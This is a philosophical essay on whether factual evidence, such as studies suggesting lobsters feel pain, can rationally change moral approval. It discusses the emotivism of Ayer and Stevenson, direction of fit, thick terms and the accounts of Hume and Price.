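# Whether factual evidence can change evaluative attitudes, and whether such a change is more than a shift of feeling

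## The question and the terms it needs

Metaethics is the study of what moral and other evaluative judgements are, including whether they are beliefs, what could make them true if they are, and what people are doing when they call something good or wrong. One of its problems is how to explain what happens when a person approves of something, learns a fact about it, and stops approving. If approval is a kind of belief, the change is easy to explain, since people often drop beliefs in response to evidence. But many philosophers have denied that approval is a belief, and on their view it is less clear whether the fact gave the person a reason to change or only caused the change, in the way a bad smell puts someone off a meal.

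Suppose Mara approves of boiling lobsters alive and believes they feel nothing. She then reads about experiments suggesting that lobsters feel pain, and she comes to disapprove.

Mara is invented, but the experiments needn't be. Kasiouras, Rotllant and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of analgesia on the response to a noxious stimulus*, gave Norway lobsters a ten-second electric shock in salt water and counted tail flips, the rapid bends of the tail with which these animals escape danger. All 13 lobsters that got the shock and no drug flipped their tails, typically about ten times. Among those that had first sat in water containing lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, 7 of 13 did so, and after an injection of aspirin only 3 of 13. Lobsters that the team handled but did not shock never flipped at all. If the current had simply been driving the muscles, the drugs should have made no difference. This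 falls short of showing that lobsters hurt. Nociception, the nervous system's registering of damage, can occur without pain, and the team claims to have met one criterion for animal pain among several. (The aspirin result is also harder to read than the lidocaine one, because no group received an injection of the alcohol and salt solution without the aspirin.)

Other work supports the same conclusion. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies and advised the UK government to treat crabs, lobsters and their relatives as sentient in animal welfare law. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, a review that uses eight criteria, reports high confidence that true crabs meet five of them and that lobsters and crayfish meet three. So Mara's new belief is reasonable, though it could be mistaken.

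Her change of heart has real counterparts too. Austria, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland have banned boiling live lobsters. The University of Gothenburg's notice about the shock experiment, *Painkillers prevent pain responses in Norway lobsters*, quotes Lynne Sneddon, one of the experimenters. She goes straight from the finding that human painkillers work on lobsters to a conclusion about conduct: "That's why it's important to care about how we treat and kill crustaceans". The difficulty is explaining what connection "that's why" expresses between the finding and the conclusion.

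### Three descriptions of one change

At least three accounts of Mara are available.

- She disapproved of causing pain all along. From the experiments she learned that boiling a lobster probably causes pain, and her standing disapproval now covered a case that it had not covered before.
- Reading about the shocked lobsters caused a new feeling in her. A photograph or a sad song about a lobster might have done the same.
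- The evidence supported a belief, namely that boiling lobsters is wrong, and she came to hold it as she might come to hold any other belief with good evidence behind it.

These accounts can overlap. Someone can accept the account based on a standing disapproval of pain whether they think that disapproval is a feeling or a belief that causing pain is wrong. A standing disapproval may also come to cover a new case through a new feeling. Asking Mara won't settle much, because she would probably say "I realised it was wrong" whichever account is correct.

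### Beliefs, attitudes and judgements

A factual belief is correct or incorrect depending on how the world is. Mara's belief that lobsters feel nothing and the belief that replaces it are both factual. An evaluative attitude is a state of being for or against something, such as approval, disapproval, desire or aversion. A person makes an evaluative judgement when they think something is good, bad, right or wrong. The two sides dispute whether an evaluative judgement is a belief or an attitude, so the term "judgement" has to stay neutral between them.

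An attitude is derived if the person holds it because of another attitude together with a factual belief, and basic otherwise. If Mara disapproves of boiling lobsters because she disapproves of causing pain and believes that boiling lobsters causes it, then her disapproval of boiling them is derived, and we would expect it to lapse if the experiments turned out to be fraudulent. Her earlier approval was probably derived as well, from a liking for fresh lobster and a belief that nobody gets hurt. Her disapproval of causing pain may be basic, or it may rest on something further; we can't tell from the story. The object of an attitude doesn't determine whether it is basic or derived, since another person might disapprove of boiling lobsters without basing that disapproval on any further attitude.

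The distinction matters because reasoning may not change both sorts of attitude in the same way. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, who defends a theory of motivation in the tradition of David Hume, holds that reasoning can change a desire only if there is a desire among its premises. Anti-Humeans dispute this. If he is right, and disapproval works as desire does, Mara can reason from facts about lobsters to disapproval of boiling them only if she already has some other attitude, such as being against pain. Reasoning from facts alone would then never change a basic attitude, although the facts might still change it in some other way.

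### Direction of fit

Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, and it is mistaken if it doesn't. Someone who has a desire wants the world to match it, and the desire isn't mistaken just because the world doesn't.

The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the word on the list would hardly correct it. If the detective has written "butter" for the margarine, the mistake is in the record, and he should change the word. The two lists might be identical word for word, but according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*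 (1998), they differ because the detective corrects a mismatch by changing the list, while the shopper corrects it by changing what is in the basket.

Turning this picture into a definition has proved hard. In the best-known attempt, Michael Smith's, *p* stands for any claim about how things are. A belief that *p* tends to go out of existence when its holder has a perception with the content that *p* is false, while a desire that *p* tends to survive such a perception and disposes its holder to bring *p* about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reply that an experienced driver may see what look like puddles on a hot road and still believe that the road is dry. An appearance ends a belief only if the person trusts the appearance. But trusting it is already a belief, so an account that adds this condition explains belief in terms of belief.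 Sobel and Copp also describe Sue, who wants the 49ers (an American football team) to win until they begin to lose. Her desire gives way to the facts much as a belief would, but it seems wrong to say that she never had it.

These objections look strong against direction of fit as a definition of belief and desire, but weaker against it as a rough guide. Sobel and Copp themselves accept that belief and desire are subject to different norms.

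For Mara a different limit matters more. Smith's test concerns only what happens to a desire when its holder perceives that the desired thing is not so. Suppose that in her approving days Mara wanted restaurants to boil their lobsters, and then came across one that didn't. That discovery would be no objection to her desire. But she learned from the experiments what the lobsters undergo, not whether anyone boils them. Similarly, Anscombe's shopper shouldn't cross out "butter" because he picked up margarine, but he might well cross it out on learning that his dinner guest can't eat butter. So one can accept the whole picture of the two lists and still think that a fact can be a good reason to give up a desire.

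### The main positions

Cognitivism is the view that evaluative judgements are beliefs, and so can be true or false. A cognitivist need not think that any evaluative judgements are true. Error theorists, for example, are cognitivists who think that all moral statements are false (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*).

Non-cognitivism is the view that evaluative judgements are, at least in essential part, attitudes rather than beliefs. Many current non-cognitivists weaken this claim and allow, for instance, that a moral judgement expresses a belief in a secondary way.

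Emotivism is the early form of non-cognitivism that A. J. Ayer and C. L. Stevenson developed in the 1930s and 1940s. It holds that ethical words express feelings or attitudes and evoke them in other people. For an emotivist, Mara's "boiling lobsters is wrong" is more like a boo than a description.

Expressivism, the later form of emotivism, explains the meaning of evaluative sentences by the attitudes they express. Van Roojen writes in *Expressivism* (2015) that its defenders have developed emotivism rather than repudiated it, by adding accounts of more complex sentences and specifying more exactly which attitudes evaluative sentences express.

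Philosophers do not always follow these definitions. Some use "expressivism" and "non-cognitivism" interchangeably, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* notes, and emotivists are also expressivists in a broad sense.

All of these positions differ from subjectivism, on which a moral claim reports the speaker's own attitude. Subjectivism is easily confused with emotivism because both tie "wrong" to disapproval. But a person can show dislike of a play by saying "I dislike this play" or by hissing, and only the remark is true or false. Subjectivists think moral claims are like the remark, while emotivists think they are like the hiss. Subjectivism is therefore a kind of cognitivism, since it holds that a moral claim expresses a belief about the speaker.

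The subjectivist account has trouble explaining moral disagreement. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, gives the example of Jane, who calls meat-eating wrong, and Eric, who calls it permitted. On the subjectivist account, Jane believes that she disapproves of it and Eric believes that he does not. Both may well be right, so their beliefs don't conflict. Non-cognitivists can say instead that their attitudes clash, which Stevenson called disagreement in attitude. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevenson also objected that if wrongness were just a matter of people's attitudes, ethical inquiry could proceed by introspection or a popular vote.

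The same oddity arises when Mara changes her mind. If "boiling lobsters is wrong" means that she disapproves of it, then her old claim that it was fine was true when she made it, and her new claim that it is wrong is true now, so she hasn't corrected a moral error. The best evidence for her new claim would be evidence about her attitude, and facts about lobsters would be relevant only because reading about them changed that attitude.

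### Three questions in one

"Can factual evidence change evaluative attitudes?" runs three questions together.

- Does evidence cause such attitudes to change?
- Can evidence make the change rational?
- Can evidence count for or against the evaluation itself?

Hardly anyone disputes that factual evidence can cause evaluative attitudes to change. Tersman observes that moral realists (who believe in objective moral truths) and non-cognitivists can agree that disagreements about non-moral facts often cause moral disagreements. For example, people may disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. Experiments are needed to determine how often evidence changes attitudes, and by how much.

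Reading something can cause a change of attitude without making the change rational. Suppose the lobster article gave Mara a headache, and that turned her against boiling lobsters. Reading it caused the change, but not by giving her a reason to disapprove. If instead she was already against causing pain and has now learned that boiling probably causes lobsters pain, her new disapproval fits with the rest of what she thinks and cares about. If she accepted all this and still approved, without being able to say why lobsters are an exception, most people would suspect that something had gone wrong in her thinking.

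A change can also be rational even if nothing counted against the evaluation. A family that plans a picnic and then hears a forecast of storms is sensible to drop the plan, but the forecast did not refute the plan, which was never true or false. Mara's approval may have been like that plan. The claim that the experiments counted against the evaluation itself is stronger. It means that they made "boiling lobsters is fine" less likely to be true, or less well supported in some other sense that a non-cognitivist would have to supply.

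People who hold the same position can answer these questions differently. Many cognitivists will say yes to all three. Error theorists are cognitivists too, but they can't say yes to the question about support, because on their view no evidence could show that anything is wrong. Even a cognitivist who believes in moral truths has to explain how to get from "it hurts" to "it is wrong", since a count of tail flips contains no premise about what is wrong. A non-cognitivist can hold that Mara's change was rational in the way that dropping the picnic was. Some non-cognitivists go further, such as Simon Blackburn, whose quasi-realism is an attempt to show, from a non-cognitivist starting point, that people are entitled to treat moral judgements as if they were true or false.

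On the mere-attitude reading, the bleakest combination of answers, evidence does cause evaluative attitudes to change, but it cannot make the change rational or count for or against the evaluation. Mara's feeling shifted when she came to disapprove, but the experiments supported only her factual belief about lobsters. The argument for this reading starts from a view that Allan attributes to Stevenson in *A Defence of Emotivism*, that no strict logical connection links facts to moral values. Stevenson also gave reasons an important role in ethical debate, as a means of changing beliefs in order to shift attitudes. The mere-attitude reading and more generous forms of non-cognitivism disagree about whether that role is more than causal. A defender of the mere-attitude reading can accept every finding about lobsters and share Mara's disapproval, while denying that the findings made her disapproval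 any more reasonable than the approval she gave up.

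## How emotivists separate belief from attitude

The mere-attitude reading depends on distinguishing what Mara came to believe about lobsters from what she came to feel about boiling them. Ayer and Stevenson both made this distinction. Ayer did so by asking how much of a moral sentence could be true or false, and Stevenson by asking what people in moral arguments disagree about and what ends their disagreement.

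### Ayer's subtraction

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer started from a test of meaning. He held that unless a sentence is true by definition, it states something only if some possible observation would bear on whether it is true. "Stealing is wrong" looked like an exception because it seems to state something, yet it is hard to say what observation would help check it.

Ayer refused to define "wrong" in terms of something observable, such as general disapproval or a loss of happiness, though this would have let moral claims pass his test for factual meaning. He pointed out that people don't contradict themselves if they say that some generally approved actions are not right, or that it is sometimes wrong to do what would cause the most happiness. He also rejected the view that people detect wrongness by a special intuition, since two moralists can each be certain of opposite things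 and have no test to decide between them.

His own answer was that a moral word adds nothing to the factual content of a sentence. Someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states that you stole the money, and that is all. "Wrongly" does the work of a horrified tone of voice. If the speaker goes on to say "Stealing money is wrong", there is no longer a particular theft to report, and on Ayer's view the sentence states nothing. The speaker is expressing a feeling, and may also be trying to arouse it in other people or get them to act. (Ayer thought that moral words differ partly in how hard they push. "It is your duty to tell the truth" is close to a command, while "it is good to tell the truth" is little more than a suggestion.)

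In Mara's remark "They were wrong to boil that lobster", emotivists count everything that an observation could bear on as belief, and whatever remains as attitude.

G. E. Moore objected that subjectivism leaves people on opposite sides of a moral question with nothing to contradict each other about. Ayer accepted that this also applies to his own view, and denied that people ever really dispute about questions of value. He said they argue that the other person has mistaken someone's motive, misjudged the effects of an action, or overlooked special circumstances. They hope their opponent will share their attitude once he has the facts right, and Ayer thought he usually does, because people who argue with one another have mostly had the same moral education. Ayer challenged doubters to invent even an imaginary argument about value that doesn't come down to a question of logic or fact.

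Mara's case fits Ayer's view well. She and a friend who still boils lobsters would probably argue about the tail flips and what they show. If both condemn needless pain, whether boiling causes it is a question of fact, and Ayer says that a person with such a principle must condemn boiling "in order to be consistent". It isn't obvious what he is entitled to mean by this, because consistency is ordinarily a matter of whether claims can be true together, and on his view the principle states nothing. The same difficulty affects his challenge. Many moral arguments take the form "you object to this, so why not to that?", and he can count that as a question of logic only if feelings can be logically inconsistent.

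If the friend accepts every fact and still approves, then on Ayer's 1936 account Mara has no arguments left. She may say that her friend has an undeveloped moral sense, but this only means that the friend has different values. She can't show that her own values are superior, and Ayer thought that people in this position end up resorting to abuse.

In 1946 he took a milder view. He allowed that two people can disagree about a value without contradicting each other, as they do about matters of taste, and that one may persuade the other with well-chosen emotive language as well as with overlooked facts. If they still disagree about the value but not about any of the facts, he thought, the discussion can go no further and it makes no sense to ask who is right. He also said that he believed this account of moral judgements on its own merits, and that it would stand even if the rest of the book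 failed. This matters because few philosophers now accept his test of meaning.

### Stevenson on disagreement

Stevenson agreed that something may be left after people settle the facts, but he was willing to call it disagreement. In *Facts and Values*, a collection of essays going back to the 1930s, Stevenson (1963) distinguishes two senses of the word. Doctors disagree in belief about the cause of an illness when they hold beliefs that can't both be true. Two people planning dinner disagree in attitude when one wants to go to a restaurant the other dislikes, since they can't both have their way. He added that in each case neither is content to leave the other's view alone. That condition looks too strong, because two people who have never heard of each other could surely disagree about boiling lobsters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* suggests, plausibly,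 that he was describing the activity of disagreeing, and that he knew people could be in a state of disagreement without doing anything about it.

People can also disagree in belief about attitudes. If A thinks that most voters will favour a new tax and B thinks they won't, they disagree about voters' attitudes, but they may feel the same way about the tax. As Stevenson remarks, people can have opposed beliefs about head colds without having opposed head colds. His objection that a popular vote can't settle what is good rests on this distinction. He gives the example of a munitions maker who declares that war is a good thing. If a poll showed that few people approved of war, the munitions maker wouldn't withdraw the remark. He might insist on it more, because he would have more people to persuade.

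Mara has changed her own mind without arguing with anybody. Stevenson at first treated uncertainty within one person as a conflict of attitudes, a sort of disagreement with oneself, but later decided that this was too simple. He imagined a man who is convinced that he ought to vote in a local election but knows nothing about the candidates. The man has no attitudes toward them that could conflict, only a wish to form some, and he forms them as he reads. Then he learns that one candidate supports a measure that would profit him and cost the town money, and he is drawn to that candidate and ashamed of being drawn. His shame is an attitude toward another of his attitudes. Mara might be in a similar position if she still wants lobster for dinner and is ashamed of wanting it. Her appetite wouldn't show that she hasn't really come to disapprove.

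### The wage dispute

Most moral arguments involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In Stevenson's main example, a union representative says that a company's workers should get more pay, and the company's representative says that they should get no more than they do. The two disagree in attitude, and they may also disagree in belief about how far the cost of living has risen, how much the workers are suffering, and what the company can afford. Stevenson nevertheless thinks that the disagreement in attitude predominates, for two reasons.

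For Stevenson, disagreement in attitude determines which beliefs are relevant to a dispute. Suppose a union is asking for higher pay, and the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago. The union will reply that this is true but irrelevant. Stevenson explains that this fact is unlikely to change anyone's present attitude to the pay claim, whereas news about the cost of living might.

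The other reason is that the argument ends when the attitudes agree. If the company comes to favor higher wages while still disputing the union's figures on living costs, the union will drop the subject. But if both sides agree on every belief that has come up and the company still opposes the raise, neither will think the dispute is settled. They may look for more facts, play on each other's emotions, go to arbitration, or give up hope of a peaceful settlement.

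The argument from relevance seems weak because a cognitivist can explain the example just as well. Wages fifty years ago have little bearing on whether the present wage is fair, so they would be irrelevant even if the two sides were disputing a belief about fairness.

The argument from how disputes end is better, but it needs revision. Suppose the company gives in because it fears a strike. It now favours the raise, yet it hasn't conceded that the raise is right, and a union representative who cared about that would want to go on arguing. Stevenson could reply that the company has come to want the raise without morally approving of it, since he distinguished moral approval from liking. On his account, someone who likes a thing is pleased when it prospers and disappointed when it doesn't, while someone who morally approves of it feels a rich security when it prospers and is indignant or shocked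 when it doesn't. But this reply helps only if we can recognise moral approval without first asking whether the company believes that the raise is right, and Stevenson himself called these descriptions rough and inaccurate.

Stevenson thought that agreement about the facts may bring agreement in attitude, because attitudes often depend on beliefs. A child, for example, stops wanting to touch a live coal on learning that it burns. But he saw no guarantee that attitudes would converge. A sympathetic man and a cold one might know all the consequences of a public dole and still be for and against it. Stevenson declined to guess how common such cases are, and he regarded the idea that science could settle every moral dispute as a useful working assumption with no evidence behind it. When the facts don't settle a dispute, people can do more than resort to the abuse Ayer described. The sympathetic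 man can describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other comes to care about them. Stevenson called this persuasion, as opposed to a rational method, and saw no reason to scorn it.

### The chess test

All of this assumes that we can tell a belief from an attitude. Stevenson took both to be dispositions, or tendencies to act, think or feel in certain ways when the occasion arises, so a person can have either without anything in particular going through their mind. He admitted that these dispositions are too complicated to specify, and in *Ethics and Language* (1944) he relied instead on an example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

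A chess expert opens weakly against a novice. An onlooker wonders whether the expert thinks the opening is strong, or knows that it is weak and is being kind. The onlooker can't tell from the move, which is the same either way. If the expert knows throughout that the opening is weak, they will use it when feeling charitable and avoid it when keen to win. If their desire to win stays the same, they will use the opening while they believe it is strong and drop it when they discover that it is weak. Belief and desire can therefore change independently, and a change in either affects the play.

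This test doesn't define belief or desire, since anyone who runs it must already know what it means to hold a belief fixed. But it is good evidence that the two are distinct.

The same test works on Mara, up to a point. Someone could share all her beliefs about lobsters and nervous systems without caring about pain in animals. And if the evidence changed again, Mara would presumably change her view of boiling again, even if she hated causing pain as much as before. But a cognitivist can accept both results, because two people who share all their factual beliefs about lobsters may still differ in a further belief about whether boiling them is wrong. The test separates factual beliefs from wants, and the judgement that boiling is wrong doesn't obviously belong with either.

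Stevenson needs another example to show that moral judgments belong with wants. He imagines a man who says we have convinced him that what he did was wrong, and that this makes him more in favour of doing it again. We would be puzzled, and we wouldn't accept that he had come to agree with us. We would probably decide that he was mocking conventional morality and really thought his action was all right. This suggests that being against something is part of judging it wrong, at least for people who care about anything.

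### Meaning as a tendency

Stevenson drew a parallel distinction within language. He used "meaning" for, roughly, a word's persistent tendency to result from or produce certain states of mind in people who speak the language. The meaning is descriptive when those states are thoughts and emotive when they are feelings or attitudes. "Wrong" therefore keeps its emotive meaning even when a bored student copies it out and nobody feels anything. This is an unusual use of "meaning", and Satris stresses in *Emotive meaning* that Stevenson wasn't proposing a theory of what meaning is. Stevenson borrowed a loose term to discuss the psychology of using words.

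A word's emotive meaning is different from the use a speaker makes of it on a particular occasion. "I am loaded down with work" can be a piece of news, a hint that a visitor should leave, or a bid for sympathy, and it means the same each time. But a word's emotive meaning does make it suitable for some uses and unsuitable for others. Suppose a guest who was bored all evening tells his hostess that he enjoyed himself. He has lied in the ordinary sense, since he said something false to make her believe it. Yet we would hesitate to say so, because the word "lied" would sound like a reproach even if we didn't intend one.

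A word's descriptive and emotive meanings can also change separately. Stevenson imagined a community in which "cultured" at first meant widely read and acquainted with the arts. People admired those qualities, so the word became a compliment. Then a man who cared more about imaginative sensitivity claimed that this was the true meaning of "culture". If he persuaded others, the word would still express praise but would describe a different quality. Stevenson called such a claim a persuasive definition.

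Stevenson denied that ethical terms are purely emotive, like "alas" or "hurrah". Someone who says "Jones ought not to have insulted Smith" normally also expresses the belief that Jones did insult Smith. Calling a man good may suggest that he is honest, humble and charitable, and in a community with settled standards people may start to define "good" in that way. In *The emotive conception of ethics and its cognitive implications* (1950), he claimed that an emotive account leaves room for more factual considerations than most of its rivals. If "good" meant "promotes survival", for instance, only facts about survival could bear on whether something was good.

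On Stevenson's account, a sentence is evaluative because it tends to express an attitude as well as any beliefs. Expressing an attitude is different from reporting it. In his early essays Stevenson had said that "X is good" means, in part, "I approve of X", but in 1963 he withdrew this claim at Moore's suggestion. Suppose a gossip with no feelings about the matter declares that Jones ought not to have insulted Smith. If someone challenges him, he has to find something to say against the insult. He doesn't have to prove that he disapproved of it when he spoke, as he would if that were part of what he had asserted.

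This revision brought Stevenson closer to Ayer, but in the same essay he moved away from him on truth. People often reply "that's true" to moral judgements, and Stevenson saw no reason for them to stop. He thought the reply follows a rule of syntax and so doesn't show that the judgements are beliefs.

### Do words work only through beliefs?

Writing in the *Philosophical Review* in 1950, Richard Brandt questioned a causal claim in Stevenson's account of emotive meaning. He contrasted the thesis that emotive words change a hearer's attitudes directly with the thesis that they do so only by changing the hearer's cognitive field, meaning what the hearer perceives and believes. Suppose a friend tells Mara that boiling lobsters is vile, and she begins to turn against it. The word "vile" might have changed her attitude directly. Or it might have made her believe that her friend would think less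 of her, or made her picture the lobster in the pot, and that belief or picture changed her attitude. If words only ever work indirectly, it is doubtful whether they have an emotive power separate from their effect on thought.

Stevenson replied to Brandt in the same journal that year. He had already written, in 1948, that it would be very strange if anything so complicated as our emotional reaction to signs varied only with our cognitive reaction to them. This is a presumption more than an argument. Better evidence comes from pairs such as "house" and "home", which he took from the linguist Leonard Bloomfield. A builder's salesman calls an empty shell a home because the word is warmer, though it describes the same building. Someone on Brandt's side could answer that "home" makes the buyer think of a family and a fire. The ideal experiment would change the word without changing any of the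 hearer's beliefs, but this would be difficult because an emotive word is also evidence about the speaker. Stevenson himself says that a convincing "hurrah!" is better evidence of enthusiasm than "I am enthusiastic".

Belief and attitude would still be two states even if every moral word worked through beliefs, because the belief would be the cause and the attitude the effect. Stevenson thought that direct emotive impact alone rarely changes an attitude for long, and that reasons have to continue what it starts. Mara changed her mind because of a count of tail flips, which has almost no emotive force.

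### Thick terms

Words such as "cruel" and "rude", which philosophers call thick terms, are a harder problem because they seem to describe and evaluate at once, whereas "good" and "wrong" mainly evaluate. Philippa Foot discussed "rude" in the 1950s. Roughly, behaviour is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Anyone who grants that a remark did this can hardly deny that it was rude, yet calling it rude criticises it. So a criticism seems to follow from the facts without an added attitude. Bernard Williams later argued that facts about the world guide how people apply such words, and that people characteristically have reasons to act when the words apply.

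John McDowell also questioned whether the descriptive part of a word like "cruel" can be learned separately from the attitude. If "cruel" were a description plus an expression of disapproval, an outsider who didn't share our attitude should be able to learn the description alone and use it to pick out the same acts we do. McDowell saw no reason to assume that this is always possible. The acts we call cruel may have nothing in common that a person could recognise without seeing the point of condemning them.

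Emotivists usually reply that the description and the attitude can be separated. A teenager may set out to be rude, know that he has succeeded, and be proud of it. "Lied" accurately describes what the bored guest did, and we avoid the word only because it carries reproach. Simon Blackburn replied to McDowell that we shouldn't be surprised if the things that provoke a shared reaction have nothing else in common. This may well be true of jokes, and nobody concludes from this that amusement is a belief.

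These replies work better for "rude" and "lied" than for "cruel", because it is hard to state what "boiling lobsters is cruel" describes without evaluating anything. "It causes pain" is too broad, since surgery can cause pain without being cruel. "It causes pain for no good reason" is closer, but "good reason" is an evaluation. If no neutral description is adequate, nobody can carry out Ayer's subtraction on that sentence.

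Stevenson needs less than Ayer does, because he can separate a belief from an attitude even where he can't separate a word's descriptive meaning from its evaluative meaning. He could point to a sadist who grants that something is cruel and enjoys it. But if "cruel" is an evaluative word and the sadist sincerely judges that the thing is cruel, then he makes an evaluative judgement without having the matching attitude. To avoid this conclusion, Stevenson would have to say that the sadist uses "cruel" with only its descriptive meaning, which proved so hard to state.

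### States that are both

The distinction between belief and attitude may also fail within the mind. Some philosophers have suggested that a moral conviction is a single state that is both a belief and a desire, which J. E. J. Altham called a "besire". A besire that boiling lobsters is wrong would be correct or incorrect, like a belief, and would by itself set Mara against boiling them, like a desire. The idea is attractive partly because it explains why Stevenson's man who favours doing wrong is so puzzling, while still allowing that moral convictions can be true.

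Belief and desire have opposite directions of fit, but this does not make besires impossible, because the belief and the desire here have different objects. The belief is that boiling lobsters is wrong, and the desire is that people stop doing it. A single state could, without contradiction, yield to evidence that boiling is harmless and persist while people go on boiling. Stevenson knew of no intelligible sense in which practical reason could be "half attitude and half belief", but he admitted that he could distinguish attitude from belief only by examples, and that a closer look might turn up something interesting.

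A better reply extends the chess test. If the belief and the desire were one state, a person couldn't lose one and keep the other. But if Mara becomes depressed, she might still say that boiling lobsters is wrong, and give her reasons, while no longer caring what happens to the lobsters. She seems to have kept the belief and lost the desire. A defender of besires can answer that she no longer sees the matter as she used to, and that her remaining belief is a different, paler one. This answer is hard to refute, but mostly because someone could give it about any case.

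Emotivists can't use this example freely. According to *Emotive Theory of Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, non-cognitivists take the attitudes that moral judgements express to be conative, meaning that they include some motivation. If Mara has lost all motivation and still judges that boiling is wrong, then her judgement isn't an attitude of that kind, and the example counts against emotivism as much as against besires. Stevenson could say that her attitude is a disposition, and that depression has stopped it from showing without removing it, much as a glass stays fragile while it is packed in straw. But then she still has the desire, and the example doesn't show that it is separate from the belief. That leaves emotivists with evidence like the chess player's case, which separates wants from beliefs about chess openings or lobsters but doesn't settle whether a moral judgement is a want or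 a belief.

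## The ways a change of belief moves an approval

A new factual belief can change what a person approves of, whether or not the approval is itself a belief. Some of the ways this can happen leave the person's other attitudes unchanged, and others may not.

### Hume's two routes

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), argued that a passion can't be true or false because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent anything. By "passions" he meant desires as well as emotions. His anger, he said, no more refers to some other object than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall. This is hard to accept about anger, since people are usually angry at someone. Hume concluded that a passion can be unreasonable only because of an accompanying belief, and only in two ways. A person may fear or hope for something that doesn't exist,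 or may choose a means that won't bring about what they want. Even then, he added, strictly speaking only the belief is unreasonable.

He also claimed that the passion ends as soon as the person sees the mistake. If someone wants a piece of fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, he stops wanting it once he is convinced that it won't. If he wants to do something only as a way of getting something else, he no longer cares about doing it once he finds out that it wouldn't work.

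The fruit example doesn't quite fit Hume's description, because the fruit exists and the mistake is about its taste. It seems best to read him broadly, as saying that a passion can rest on any false belief about the thing a person fears or wants.

Hume probably exaggerates how smoothly feelings follow a corrected belief. A nervous flyer can be sure the plane is safe and still grip the armrest. Hume's claim is more plausible when we want to do something only as a means to an end. Few people still want to queue for tickets once they learn the tickets have sold out.

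On Hume's account, the belief gets its influence from another passion. People are averse to pain, and their aversion spreads from the pain to whatever they believe causes it. Reasoning finds the causes, but if a person cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one led to the other would leave them indifferent.

Hume described a further role for facts in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He argued that we should neither blame nor approve of a killing until we know whether the dead man was the aggressor. Once we know all the circumstances, there is nothing left to reason about, and we either feel blame or don't. Hume contrasted this with geometry, where we use known relations between the parts of a triangle to infer a new one, whereas a moral judge already knows all the relations and responds to them as a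 whole.

He used this to separate mistakes of fact from mistakes of right. Oedipus killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father, and that information might have stopped him. Nero knew that Agrippina was his mother and had every other relevant fact when he killed her. He lacked a feeling, because flattery and a long run of crimes had hardened him, so new information wouldn't have stopped him.

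If we had to know every relevant fact before judging, we would hardly ever judge anything. The Oxford philosopher H. H. Price gave a more realistic account in *Moral Beliefs*, from the Gifford Lectures. Price says that if he thinks, without being certain, that you deliberately caused someone great pain, he disapproves, but only provisionally. He adds that a reasonable person's disapproval is about as firm as the belief behind it. It may stay provisional even when the facts are certain, for instance if someone had to lie to keep a secret. Price's account seems right about Mara. The lobster experiments are suggestive but not conclusive, so we would expect her to say that boiling is probably wrong.

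### Means and kinds

Suppose Mara hears that some cooks chill lobsters on ice before boiling them. She approves, because she thinks the cold numbs the lobsters. If she learns that it doesn't, her approval will probably lapse, and if she learns that the cold itself hurts them, she will turn against chilling. In both cases she still wants lobsters not to suffer, and only her belief about what chilling does to them has changed.

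In 1950 Stevenson stated the general principle that a person who approves of Y, and comes to believe that X causes Y, will approve of X more strongly. A single such belief often isn't decisive, because X has other effects. He imagined a measure that would make a society more likely to survive, which most people would count in its favour. But if they also learned that the result would be like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, secure but so unimaginative that its literature had shrunk to advertising slogans, many would think the measure wasn't worth it. Each belief affects their approval by connecting the measure with something else they care about.

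An approval can also change because a person finds that something belongs to a kind they already approve or disapprove of. In the Gifford Lectures, Price gives the example of one of his teachers, who strongly disapproved of pictorial advertisements because he thought they were a way of lying without making a statement. A railway poster for a seaside town, for instance, gives the impression that the sun always shines there without stating it. The teacher disapproved of all deliberate deception, believed that displaying such posters was deliberate deception, and so disapproved of displaying them. Price compares this to a syllogism in which only the middle step, the belief, is true or false. If someone persuaded the teacher that the posters fool nobody, he would lose that belief and with it his ground for objecting.

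The general attitude can also be the one that changes. In the Gifford Lectures' *Moral Beliefs Continued*, Price considers someone who approves of everyone who helps a neighbour, and admits that William helped a blind man across the street, but doesn't approve of what William did. This person has in effect withdrawn the general approval. So believing that a case falls under a general attitude doesn't determine whether the general attitude or the attitude to the case will change.

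Mara's change of mind fits either pattern. She may be against pain and have learned that boiling causes it, or she may be against hurting animals and have learned that boiling a lobster counts as hurting one. The difference would show if she then learned that most lobsters left in the sea die in much greater pain. Her disapproval would weaken if it came from an aversion to pain, wherever it occurs, but it might not change if she objects to people inflicting pain.

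### What an emotion takes for granted

A woman gives a talk, sees a colleague laughing in the back row, and is furious with him. Afterwards she learns that he was laughing at a message on his phone. Her anger at him ends, or at least it should, because she was angry with him for mocking her and he hadn't. Her general attitude to mockery need not be involved. She may stay irritable for an hour, and even look for something else to be angry about, but it would be odd to describe her as still angry about the laugh.

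Approval takes things for granted in a similar way. In Price's example, we admire a man for telling the truth, because what he said was true. We then find out that he believed it was false and meant to deceive us, so he had not shown the honesty we approved of.

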